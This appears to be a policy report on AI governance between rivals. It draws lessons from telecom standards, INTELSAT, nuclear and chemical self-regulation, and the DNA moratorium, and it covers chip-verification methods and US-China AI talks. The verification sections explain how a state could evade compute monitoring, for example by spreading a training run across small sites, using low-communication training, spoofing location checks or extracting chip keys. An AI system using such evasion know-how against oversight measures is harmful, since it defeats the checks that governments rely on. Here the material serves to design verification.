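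Each standard contained patents, so the choice of standard also determined who would pay royalties to whom. Samizdata says that China resented the payments demanded for W-CDMA and CDMA2000. *3G in China* reports that the Chinese government also thought its huge home market justified a standard of its own. The US government argued that governments should not choose technologies. It objected when Europe picked W-CDMA in 1998, and again when South Korea planned to reserve a licence for CDMA2000. Yet RCR Wireless reports that some members of Congress tried to require Iraq's new networks to use American-built CDMA.

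The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, had hoped for a single world standard for mobile phones. In 2000 it instead approved a family of standards that included all three competing ones. This ended the dispute, but phones built to different standards remained incompatible.

The harm was clearest in China, where the government held back 3G until its own standard was ready. *China's 3G Wireless Ambitions Delayed* (Berniker, 2003) had already reported a delay. By mid-2007 there were more than 450 million 3G subscribers in 134 countries, and none in China. The government issued licences in January 2009, one for each standard, and gave TD-SCDMA to the largest operator. Figures from Knowledge at Wharton's *中国3G技术之赌局* (2011) allow a rough comparison two years later.

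| Operator | Standard | All customers | 3G customers | 3G share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China Mobile** | TD-SCDMA | Over 600 million | 27 million | Under 5% |
| **China Unicom** | W-CDMA | 174.5 million | 18.5 million | 11% |
| **China Telecom** | CDMA2000 | About 100 million | 16.4 million | About 16% |

China Mobile had moved the smallest share of its customers to 3G. Knowledge at Wharton blames slow, unstable connections and a limited selection of phones, since manufacturers preferred to design for more popular standards. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of customers China Mobile had.

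The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* found that distinctively Chinese standards had mostly failed in the market, and that foreign companies owned most of the patents in TD-SCDMA. But it also found that the standards were useful to China as a trade tool against foreign licence fees. A government can therefore have reason to keep an inferior standard, at least until it gets better terms on the common one.

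### Why 4G converged

By the time operators were choosing a fourth-generation (4G) standard, smartphones had filled their networks with data, and the operators wanted equipment that manufacturers sold everywhere. CDMA2000 was losing ground, and China Economic Review's *4G laying the groundwork* noted that it had no clear path to 4G, unlike the other two standards. Verizon, the largest American operator using CDMA2000, announced in 2007 that it would switch to LTE, the successor to W-CDMA. Qualcomm abandoned its rival to LTE a year later.

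Patents had become less of an obstacle. LTE used a different radio technique, so Qualcomm's older CDMA patents gave it less control. Qualcomm also held important LTE patents, but so did European, Korean and Chinese companies, and all of them could earn royalties from a common standard. Companies that helped write the standard also agreed to license their essential patents on fair and reasonable terms.

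3GPP, the institution that wrote LTE, brought together standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan, South Korea and China, which gave China a place inside the common standard. One version of LTE sends and receives on separate frequencies, while TD-LTE, which China did most to develop, alternates between sending and receiving on a single frequency. Nakagawa, who studies China's technology industry, explains that TD-LTE avoided the isolation of TD-SCDMA because manufacturers could make products that handled both versions of LTE, so foreign operators could use TD-LTE for extra capacity. Most operators still chose the other version, but Weinland expected China Mobile's enormous customer base to offset much of the other version's lead.

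In terms of the earlier three-power example, each side now gained less from having its own standard and more from sharing one. Neither change came from a diplomatic bargain. A new generation of technology also helped, because operators had to replace their equipment anyway.

The fifth generation of mobile networks (5G) had a single standard almost from the start. By then the United States regarded Huawei, a Chinese company with a large share of the 5G patents, as a security threat, and in 2019 it restricted American companies' dealings with it. Some American engineers held back from standards meetings that Huawei attended, for fear of breaking the law, until the Commerce Department issued a rule in 2020 that allowed them to take part. The common standard survived this loss of trust, but it did not get Huawei's equipment into American networks. A shared method for testing AI models could likewise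 coexist with controls on chips, but it would do little to remove them.

### WAPI and the price of secrecy

China also tried to impose a national standard, announcing in December 2003 that all wireless network equipment sold in the country must use WAPI, a Chinese security standard, in place of ordinary Wi-Fi. Early Wi-Fi encryption did have serious flaws, but Cromer (2005), in *China's WAPI Policy*, found it unclear whether WAPI was any safer. Foreign manufacturers could obtain the technology only by partnering with an approved Chinese company. Cromer counts two dozen such companies, while Ellinger (2006) counts eleven.

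According to Tech Monitor, the IEEE, the engineering association behind the Wi-Fi standards, warned that WAPI would leave more than 200 million existing devices unsupported. Intel called WAPI an unnecessary trade barrier, and the American government objected. In April 2004, China indefinitely postponed the rule requiring WAPI, weeks before it was due to take effect.

China then asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt WAPI. The competing proposal, 802.11i, also fixed Wi-Fi's flaws and worked with far more of the equipment already in use. In 2006 ISO's members chose 802.11i by a wide margin. InformationWeek reported 86% support for 802.11i and 22% for WAPI, while China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* reported that eight of 25 members supported WAPI. Voters worried most about WAPI's lack of openness. The Chinese side accused the Americans of "dirty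 tricks". A year earlier, it had complained that "international monopoly forces" were blocking WAPI, China Daily (2005) reported.

WAPI survived alongside Wi-Fi. From 2009, Chinese regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI, and foreign manufacturers complied. Adding a second standard to a phone was cheap, whereas replacing Wi-Fi would have made Chinese devices incompatible with equipment used elsewhere.

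Secrecy is especially harmful to a security standard, because users have to trust that its designers left no hidden weakness. When the United States needed a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it invited designs from any country, let cryptographers attack them in public and chose one by two Belgians, which became AES. People who distrust the American government can use AES because they can examine it themselves. By contrast, ISO adopted a random-number generator promoted by the National Security Agency, and cryptographers later concluded that it probably contained a back door.

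Rivals who wanted a common test for dangerous AI capabilities would have the same reasons to demand openness, but it would be harder to achieve. If they published the questions, developers could train models to pass, and some of the answers might help a reader build a weapon. They could publish the method and keep the questions secret, but each side would then have to trust whoever wrote the questions.

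### INTELSAT's shared service

From 1964 the international organisation INTELSAT ran the first global network of communications satellites. The United States was years ahead of Europe and the Soviet Union in this technology and wanted influence in developing countries. It was willing to share the service, and even much of the equipment, but not the means of putting a satellite into orbit.

INTELSAT members built and owned Earth stations, the ground equipment that exchanges signals with satellites. American and British engineers gave seminars on how to run them, in enough detail to specify which books a station should keep. By 1979 there were stations in the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania. Rockets were more sensitive because they are similar to missiles. The United States restricted exports of launch technology, and until 1983 every INTELSAT satellite was launched from Florida.

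The division carried some risk. In 1972 the American defence secretary opposed selling an Earth station to China because it could improve military communications. European governments also complained that Comsat, the American company that managed the network, steered business to American manufacturers. Comsat started with about 60% of the votes, but the members eventually negotiated its share down to 40%.

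American control of launches also gave other countries a reason to develop their own rockets. When France and Germany wanted to launch a communications satellite, Symphonie, the United States agreed only on condition that they did not use it commercially. European governments went on to develop the Ariane rocket, which carried an INTELSAT satellite in 1983. The arrangement had delayed the spread of launch technology and probably saved poorer countries the cost of pursuing it, but it could not stop a determined ally from acquiring it.

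An AI developer can similarly let customers use a model over the internet while keeping the model itself. A government could offer such access to countries that accept its safety rules. However, a rival can use a model's answers to train another model, whereas countries could not learn to build rockets by making telephone calls over a satellite. Customers could also use the model to plan an attack. INTELSAT's terms also depended on a large American lead. Access to American models might persuade a country with no frontier developer to accept the rules, but it would mean much less to China, which has several.

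### INPO and Responsible Care

Compatibility standards need little policing, but a company can neglect a safety standard for years and save money until something goes wrong. After disasters damaged their reputations, two American industries tried to police themselves in very different ways.

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led utilities to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they supported INPO because they recognized that what one utility did affected all the others. INPO sends its own staff and experienced people from other utilities to inspect each plant. Wallace describes their evaluations as intrusive and based on performance. INPO reports to the utilities' chief executives. The industry helps write INPO's standards, but INPO has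 the final say on them.

INPO cannot close a plant, but insurers and the regulator can act on what it finds. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that insurers use INPO's standards to decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. Devanney, a blogger, says a plant outside INPO would find insurance almost impossible to get. He also points out that federal law makes nuclear operators share the cost of one another's accidents. INPO has twice given the regulator its assessment of a plant, which in one case led to a shutdown.

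The chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. The association required members to adopt ten principles and more than 100 management practices, which required companies to reduce pollution, for example, without specifying by how much. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

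To find out whether this worked, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with non-members. They used government records from 1987 to 1996 on the toxic emissions of 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, and gave more weight to more poisonous chemicals. They then measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

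Members of Responsible Care already polluted more than comparable companies. Between 1990 and 1996 they also improved more slowly relative to others in their branch, although this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies. That stricter test relies on companies that joined or left, and few did. In a separate comparison with the years before the programme, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2. Members' slower improvement may reflect fuller reporting of their emissions or easy cuts made earlier. The study therefore provides no evidence that Responsible Care reduced pollution, and only weak evidence that it made matters worse.

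Later research partly filled this gap. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used methods designed to correct for differences between companies that chose to join and those that didn't. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. The programme did better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest it prevented between 0.7 and 3 a year for every 100 plants. Members had more reason of their own to prevent explosions than to cut pollution, because an explosion costs a company money and attracts immediate attention.

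| | INPO | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| **Members** | Every American nuclear utility | About 160 chemical companies by 1996 |
| **Who checks** | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Mainly the company itself |
| **What they check** | How well the plant runs | Progress in adopting management practices |
| **If a member fails** | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Offers of help; expulsion in theory |
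| **Evidence of results** | Better safety record, but no non-members for comparison | No faster cuts in pollution; fewer accidents |

### Inspection, sanctions and reputation

Adding inspectors was not enough to make Responsible Care effective. The association made certification by outside auditors compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. The auditors checked that a company had a system for managing safety and pollution, which it can have without polluting less, whereas INPO's inspectors watch people operate a reactor.

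Sanctions probably explain more of the difference. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs informed outsiders who can impose penalties, and note that antitrust law often limits how far a trade association can punish its own members. INPO avoided much of this problem because the regulator and the insurers could penalize its members.

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect, so that alone cannot explain why one programme worked better. A shared reputation can even weaken a programme. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the industry set up Responsible Care, which helped the companies but also removed some of the pressure to improve. King later took a kinder view of the programme in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, citing newer research in which participants were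 more likely to have environmental systems that reduced toxic waste.

INPO has a strong reputation, but its success is hard to prove. Every utility belongs, so nobody can compare members with non-members, and federal regulation also became stricter after Three Mile Island. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Both INPO and the regulator had missed the damage. The regulator's present chairman praises INPO as far more intrusive than his own agency, but Camacho notes that the chairman has also used the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer federal inspections. Cutting inspections far enough could remove part of what makes INPO effective.

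### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Scientists have sometimes paused risky research without inspectors to enforce the pause. In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments combining DNA from different organisms, because they might create new diseases. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with precautions graded by risk, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its grants. The pause lasted only seven months, the experiments were not yet worth much money, and the scientists depended on public funding and on one another's good opinion. The pause did not restrain the secret Soviet biological weapons programme.

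### AI companies as a club

The small number of frontier developers gives them one advantage over the chemical industry. Suppose an accident causes an industry to lose 100 units of trust, and all its members share the loss equally. Each of Responsible Care's 160 companies would lose about 0.6 units and each of INPO's 27 members 3.7, but each of five AI developers would lose 20, which would give them good reason to watch one another. This assumes that the public blames the whole industry. If customers blame only the company responsible, its competitors may gain from the accident.

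Competition also makes the nuclear model harder to copy. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly and could share knowledge without losing customers. An engineer from one AI company who inspected another would see what the two compete over. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the presidential commission considered a body like INPO for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that it would supplement strong federal regulation. Oil companies guard their methods too, and the commission titled its chapter on industry reform *Safety is not proprietary*. The industry set up a safety centre in 2011 but placed it inside its own lobbying association.

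Another difficulty is that new companies may not join. Camacho found only one member of INPO's scheme for suppliers among nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors. Some said it was too early to commit. A former regulator thought that newcomers, who had not yet seen the benefits, were more likely to regard membership as red tape. AI developers that expect to overtake the leaders could take the same view of a safety club the leaders had founded.

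These cases suggest three questions to ask about AI companies' voluntary pledges: who may inspect the company, whether they examine the models or only the paperwork, and what happens if they find a breach. If an American company broke a pledge, state regulators, insurers or large customers could penalize it. American and Chinese companies have no common regulator, so under a pledge between them, each company would depend on a foreign government to punish its competitor.

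The choice of cases affects these conclusions. A history of mobile standards that stopped in 2009 would describe a failure, and many technical standards, including railway gauges, have stayed divided for more than a century. INPO is cited so often partly because few industries have produced anything like it. INPO and Responsible Care also differ in membership size, competition and regulation as well as inspections, so comparing the two cannot show how much each difference mattered. Some people believe that a short lead in AI would give a company or government lasting power over its rivals, but none of those involved in these cases believed that about phones, chemicals or electricity.

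## Technical studies of verification

To check a limit on AI training, an inspector would have to establish how many AI chips a country has, where they are and what they are used for. In *How to Catch a GPU*, named after the type of chip used to train most models, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide this work into three tasks. Inspectors must bring every new chip under monitoring, find existing undeclared chips, and make sure that monitored chips are not used for forbidden work. Eight earlier proposals for AI agreements concentrate on monitored chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden chips to cause the first failures.

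How good the checks must be depends on who might try to evade them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume a government willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion. They suggest that verification should aim to make a secret training run take more than a hundred times as long.

### Counting and inspecting chips

Supply-chain accounting starts at the factories, where inspectors could count new chips as they leave and follow them to a data centre. Inspectors would have few sites to watch, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines.

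Chips already in use are harder to count. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for. Even a known owner may not disclose where its chips are. Epoch's survey of the largest data centres located only 15% of the total.

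Sales documents can fill some gaps, but smugglers forge them and chips often pass through several resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates document checks as the least effective way to locate chips and site inspections as one of the most effective. Inspectors would visit a data centre, compare the chips' serial numbers with a registry and perhaps leave cameras behind.

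Inspectors can still be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with copied labels to stand in for equipment already sent to China, and one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. A secret cryptographic key can also be used to authenticate a chip that is switched on, and is harder to copy than a label.

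Avellar and Grunewald propose that inspectors send owners random requests to deliver particular chips to a nearby American embassy or other office within 24 to 48 hours, so that inspectors don't have to travel to the chips. If an owner had secretly sold 3% of its chips, a request for 100 chips would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time. If the owner had sold only 0.3%, the chance would be 26%, and inspectors would need to request about 1,000 chips to raise it to 95%. Inspectors could not use this method to find chips that were never on the registry.

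### Satellites and electricity records

Researchers often measure data centres in H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. A site with 10,000 of them uses about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, which turns into heat, so the site needs an unusually large cooling plant for the size of its building. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed every one below.

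A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 of the chips fit in a 12-metre container. Electricity records are also ambiguous, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw steady power day and night, as data centres do. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines.

The 10 MW figure comes from a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. It also assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

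### Checking location from a distance

Timing a chip's replies can also help to verify its location. A server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge, the chip answers using its secret key, and the server times the reply. A signal in ordinary optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of five milliseconds or less means the chip is within about 500 kilometres of the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

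The American chip industry has disagreed over whether this is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called compulsory tracking "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, had told Congressman Bill Foster that tracking was feasible, although Foster had nothing in writing. Nvidia was by then offering its own location tool, and in November it required specialist cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5% of Epoch's total.

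Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. The version Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* gives the Commerce Department a year to require security checks on exported chips. The department could choose periodic audits instead of location signals, but Rehman points out that an owner who knows when an audit is coming can move the evidence.

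Location checks do not work while a chip is in transit or in storage. A cheat might use a faster connection to make a chip seem closer than it is, or take control of one of the servers. Even an accurate location does not identify the user. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A treaty would also require both sides to trust the servers, and Beijing is unlikely to accept a system that an American company runs for the American government.

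### Finding out what chips are doing

Machines training a large model together constantly exchange updates, but once the model is in use, each group of chips can answer users' questions almost independently. An inspector could therefore cap the traffic between machines at a level that allows ordinary use but makes training impractically slow.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tested limits on traffic between machines in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, using four Nvidia chips in two machines. Training produced about 1 gigabyte of traffic per second, while answering questions produced about 10 kilobytes, or 100,000 times less. A cap of 1 megabyte per second was enough for generating text, images and video, but training could not finish in a reasonable time. They also tested DiLoCo, a training method in which the machines exchanged updates only once every 500 steps. It cut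 total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts of traffic were still easy to detect.

The prototype ran on the inspected party's own machines, so that party could easily have falsified the readings. A traffic cap also cannot stop training that fits within one group of chips. It may miss reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many of its own attempts, because most of that work resembles ordinary use of a model. Developers may also find ways to train with less communication than DiLoCo needs.

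Network taps collect more evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable that carries information in or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that changes if the data changes. An auditor who had the codes could later demand the original data, check that it matched, and have a separate facility analyse it without exposing its contents. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention two prototypes of these taps, from 2025 and 2026.

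Scher and Thiergart describe a way to verify a data centre's computing without checking every calculation. The data centre logs its work, and inspectors rerun a sample. The owner must then show that the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. The scheme also requires a data centre that both sides trust to rerun the work without leaking it.

Devices on the chips could do some of this automatically. A secure processor, like those Aarne and Petrie describe, might compare a chip's memory with the work its owner has declared and report only whether the two match. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough for this were at least two years away. They estimated that a separate processor, sealed in a case with an existing chip, would take one or two years to develop and about another year to produce and install.

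The main danger is that someone extracts the secret key, because another machine could then answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's location tool suggests that existing chips are good enough for export checks, but a government has better laboratories than most smugglers, so it could extract a key more easily. Each side would also need to be sure that the other had not built in a back door.

Interviews and whistleblowers can reveal a project's purpose as well as its location. Scher and Thiergart expect them to be effective for many kinds of agreement. But a small site employs few people who could talk, and a witness may be mistaken or afraid of punishment. The Soviet biological weapons programme was huge, yet Western governments took years to learn its scale.

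| Method | Readiness | What the other side learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Supply-chain accounting** | Feasible for new chips, incomplete for old ones | How much compute a country has and how fast it is growing |
| **Site inspection** | Available now | Equipment, layout and security |
| **Satellites and electricity records** | Available now for sites above about 10 MW | Location and size of a site |
| **Location checks** | In limited commercial use | A chip's approximate location |
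| **Traffic monitoring** | Prototypes | Little from volume alone; more from taps |
| **Devices on chips** | Not yet secure against governments | Possibly only whether the rules are being kept |
| **Interviews and whistleblowers** | Available now | Whatever the witness knows |

### How many chips a secret run needs

A chip that can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ calculations a day if training uses 40% of its capacity. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's law, takes 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips for 100 days.

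| Size of training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Share of 20.2 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| **10²⁵ (European threshold)** | 2,900 | 0.014% |
| **10²⁶ (Californian threshold)** | 29,000 | 0.14% |
| **10²⁷** | 290,000 | 1.4% |

An inventory that covered 99% of the world's chips would still miss 202,000, enough to complete the 10²⁶ run in about two weeks. If a million chips are unaccounted for, as Koopmanschap and Barten suggest, a cheat would need to gather only 3% of them. This is harder than it sounds, because the missing chips probably have many owners and some are slower than an H100, though newer chips are faster, so fewer of those would be needed.

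A site with 29,000 H100s would use about 29 MW, and satellites would probably find it if nobody hid it. But a cheat could run 7,900 chips for a year and stay below 10 MW. If training used only 30% of the chips' capacity, it would take 10,600 chips, which would use just over 10 MW. The cheat could also divide the work among six sites with about 5,000 chips each and connect them with a method such as DiLoCo, with some loss of efficiency. Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

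### What happens when training gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the amount needed falls by two thirds each year. The table shows what it would take to reproduce the capability of the 10²⁶ run in 100 days.

| Years from now | Calculations needed | H100s for 100 days | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29 MW |
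| **1** | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| **2** | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| **3** | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,100 | 1 MW |

After about a year, the secret site falls below the size that satellites can reliably detect. After three years, its cooling equipment could pass for a supermarket's. The site would become hard to detect after about 18 months if the compute needed fell by only half a year, and in less than six months if it fell by 90% a year. Faster chips would shorten all these periods if they also did more work for the same power.

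A fixed limit on compute would therefore allow increasingly dangerous models every year. Lowering the limit would preserve its purpose but subject many more chip owners to inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten found strict limits in four proposed agreements, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The strictest, a draft by Scher and colleagues, would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100s. Under the earlier assumptions, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ calculations, but only 18 days to reach 10²², the level at which it would start monitoring training.

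Reducing the compute needed to train a dangerous model weakens the monitoring of known chips less than the search for hidden ones. Inspectors can still monitor a known chip however little compute such a model needs, although monitoring costs more as the number of sites grows. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Governments could also restrict the research that makes training cheaper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how they might check compliance. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people can currently advance the most capable systems, so inspectors could monitor compute use and interview those researchers. But AI is likely to automate some of this research, which would leave fewer people to interview. Such checks would also be more intrusive than counting chips, because inspectors would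 have to judge which ideas scientists may pursue.

### Whether governments would consent

Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Most of the advanced methods they describe still need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them. For example, if foreign governments could not trust a chip's own report, the host government could let their inspectors stand next to the chip. The conclusion assumes political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but on a global scale.

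Koopmanschap and Barten make a similar assumption when they call monitoring of known chips technically sufficient. If inspectors could not resolve a doubt about a data centre, they could have it shut down. That would stop a forbidden training run, but it would also cut off any hospital or bank using the same chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, and do not explain how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement or what would happen after a breach.

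Some verification methods need no permission from the country under inspection. Anyone with a satellite can photograph a data centre, intelligence services can recruit informants, and the United States can ask its own companies where they sent their chips. Other methods need cooperation: aircraft need access to airspace, electricity monitoring needs the utilities' help, and traffic taps need access to the building. Satellites lose much of their value as training gets cheaper, and the methods that remain more useful mostly depend on consent. An agreement that began with outside observation alone would probably become steadily less reliable unless the parties later admitted inspectors.

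Better technology could make consent easier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) describe a workable scheme that combines simple verification devices in data centres with a jointly verified facility for private computations. Developing these early could reduce the cost of a later agreement and the security worries about it. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where governments would strongly object to inspection on political grounds.

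### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could develop some of this technology together. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, because both countries wanted to avoid an accidental war. The two also worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests.

In an April 2025 study, Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of AI safety research in which rivals might work together. They consider whether cooperation could expose secrets, advance a rival's AI, or let a partner use the project to do harm. They judge research on verification and shared protocols better suited to cooperation than joint infrastructure or joint model evaluations.

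Verification research mostly develops ways to check claims about a system, such as how much compute its training used, so it need not make the system more capable. But engineers who design a device for a rival's chips may learn how those chips work, and a partner could hide a back door that later lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that the partners publish their designs and pay outsiders to find flaws. Some designs also work without detailed knowledge of the chip.

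Protocols carry even less risk because they usually record what all parties already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on general rules for protecting a model from theft, while keeping their own security measures secret. The main danger is political, since governments and companies may try to write standards that favour themselves.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because chips and research software that help with safety can also help build more capable systems. A partner might also tamper with them. Joint evaluations can require sensitive knowledge, for instance when experts test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. Bucknall and colleagues do not advise rivals to avoid these areas altogether. General testing software, such as the British government's Inspect, reveals few secrets even if the tests run on it are confidential.

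These rankings are expert judgements about risk, and Bucknall and colleagues did not compare how useful each kind of research would be. Gan's model of a pause gives a rough estimate of the benefits. In the example described earlier, Gan finds that matching safety research on both sides would extend the agreement from about 19 months to 25.5 if the two sides could verify it.

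## The record of dealings between governments

No agreement on AI between the United States and China has used any of these verification methods. Since 2023 the two governments have produced one written understanding about nuclear weapons, two dialogues, a plan for an emergency channel and a promise about military decisions that exists only in officials' spoken accounts. Larger groups of states have produced several declarations, a treaty on human rights and two United Nations bodies.

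### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

In November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their officials should talk about the dangers of AI. Those officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive". *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, used similar words. The meeting produced no joint statement or decision, which China-US Focus (2024) says people had expected.

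Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account. The Americans wanted to discuss AI systems that escape human control. The Chinese officials treated this as an academic question and turned the conversation to American export controls, which they considered an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

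Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* gives a different reason why the Geneva channel did not last: both governments had sent generalist diplomats and security officials, and no institution with technical knowledge of advanced models had a stake in keeping the talks going. The two explanations call for different remedies. Technical experts might have persuaded their Chinese counterparts that loss of control was a real danger, but they could not have changed the export controls.

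Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is narrower than an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes it. A state could still use AI to sort radar warnings or suggest targets, as long as a person decided whether to launch. The understanding has no inspections. It is also shallow, in the sense that Downs and colleagues apply to treaties, because neither government was known to want a machine making the launch decision. Sullivan valued it mainly as proof that the two sides could agree on something about AI. He urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but found them uninterested, and the dialogue lapsed for two years.

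### Mythos and the return to talks

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from general release. According to the Los Angeles Times, the model alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, who quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to restart official talks. The Chinese side reported the agreement in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society notes that Washington initially issued no parallel statement and takes this as a sign that the American government was less ready.

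Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that Washington changed its mind because Trump, confident of the American lead, felt free to talk. This fits the prediction by Roussel and colleagues that a clear front-runner can show restraint more safely, but it is a weak test of their model because agreeing to talk gives up much less than slowing down. On the Chinese side, Daniel Remler, an American official who had been in Geneva, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair". The newspaper noted a familiar pattern in which Beijing says it is behind and wins concessions in negotiations.

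Chinese scholars close to the subject proposed modest steps. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argued for practical cooperation alongside competition. The newsletter AI Safety in China summarises a proposal for technical exchanges on testing, shared terminology, and joint crisis exercises for officials from both countries. One reason given was that each government could mistake a malfunction in the other's AI for a deliberate attack.

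The United States assigned the AI dialogue to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent because it had grown out of the trade negotiations he led. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September AI discussions as part of economic and trade consultations. This arrangement makes it easier to trade a concession on AI for one on tariffs, but it also means a dispute over tariffs could interrupt the safety talks.

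### Two versions of the September agreement

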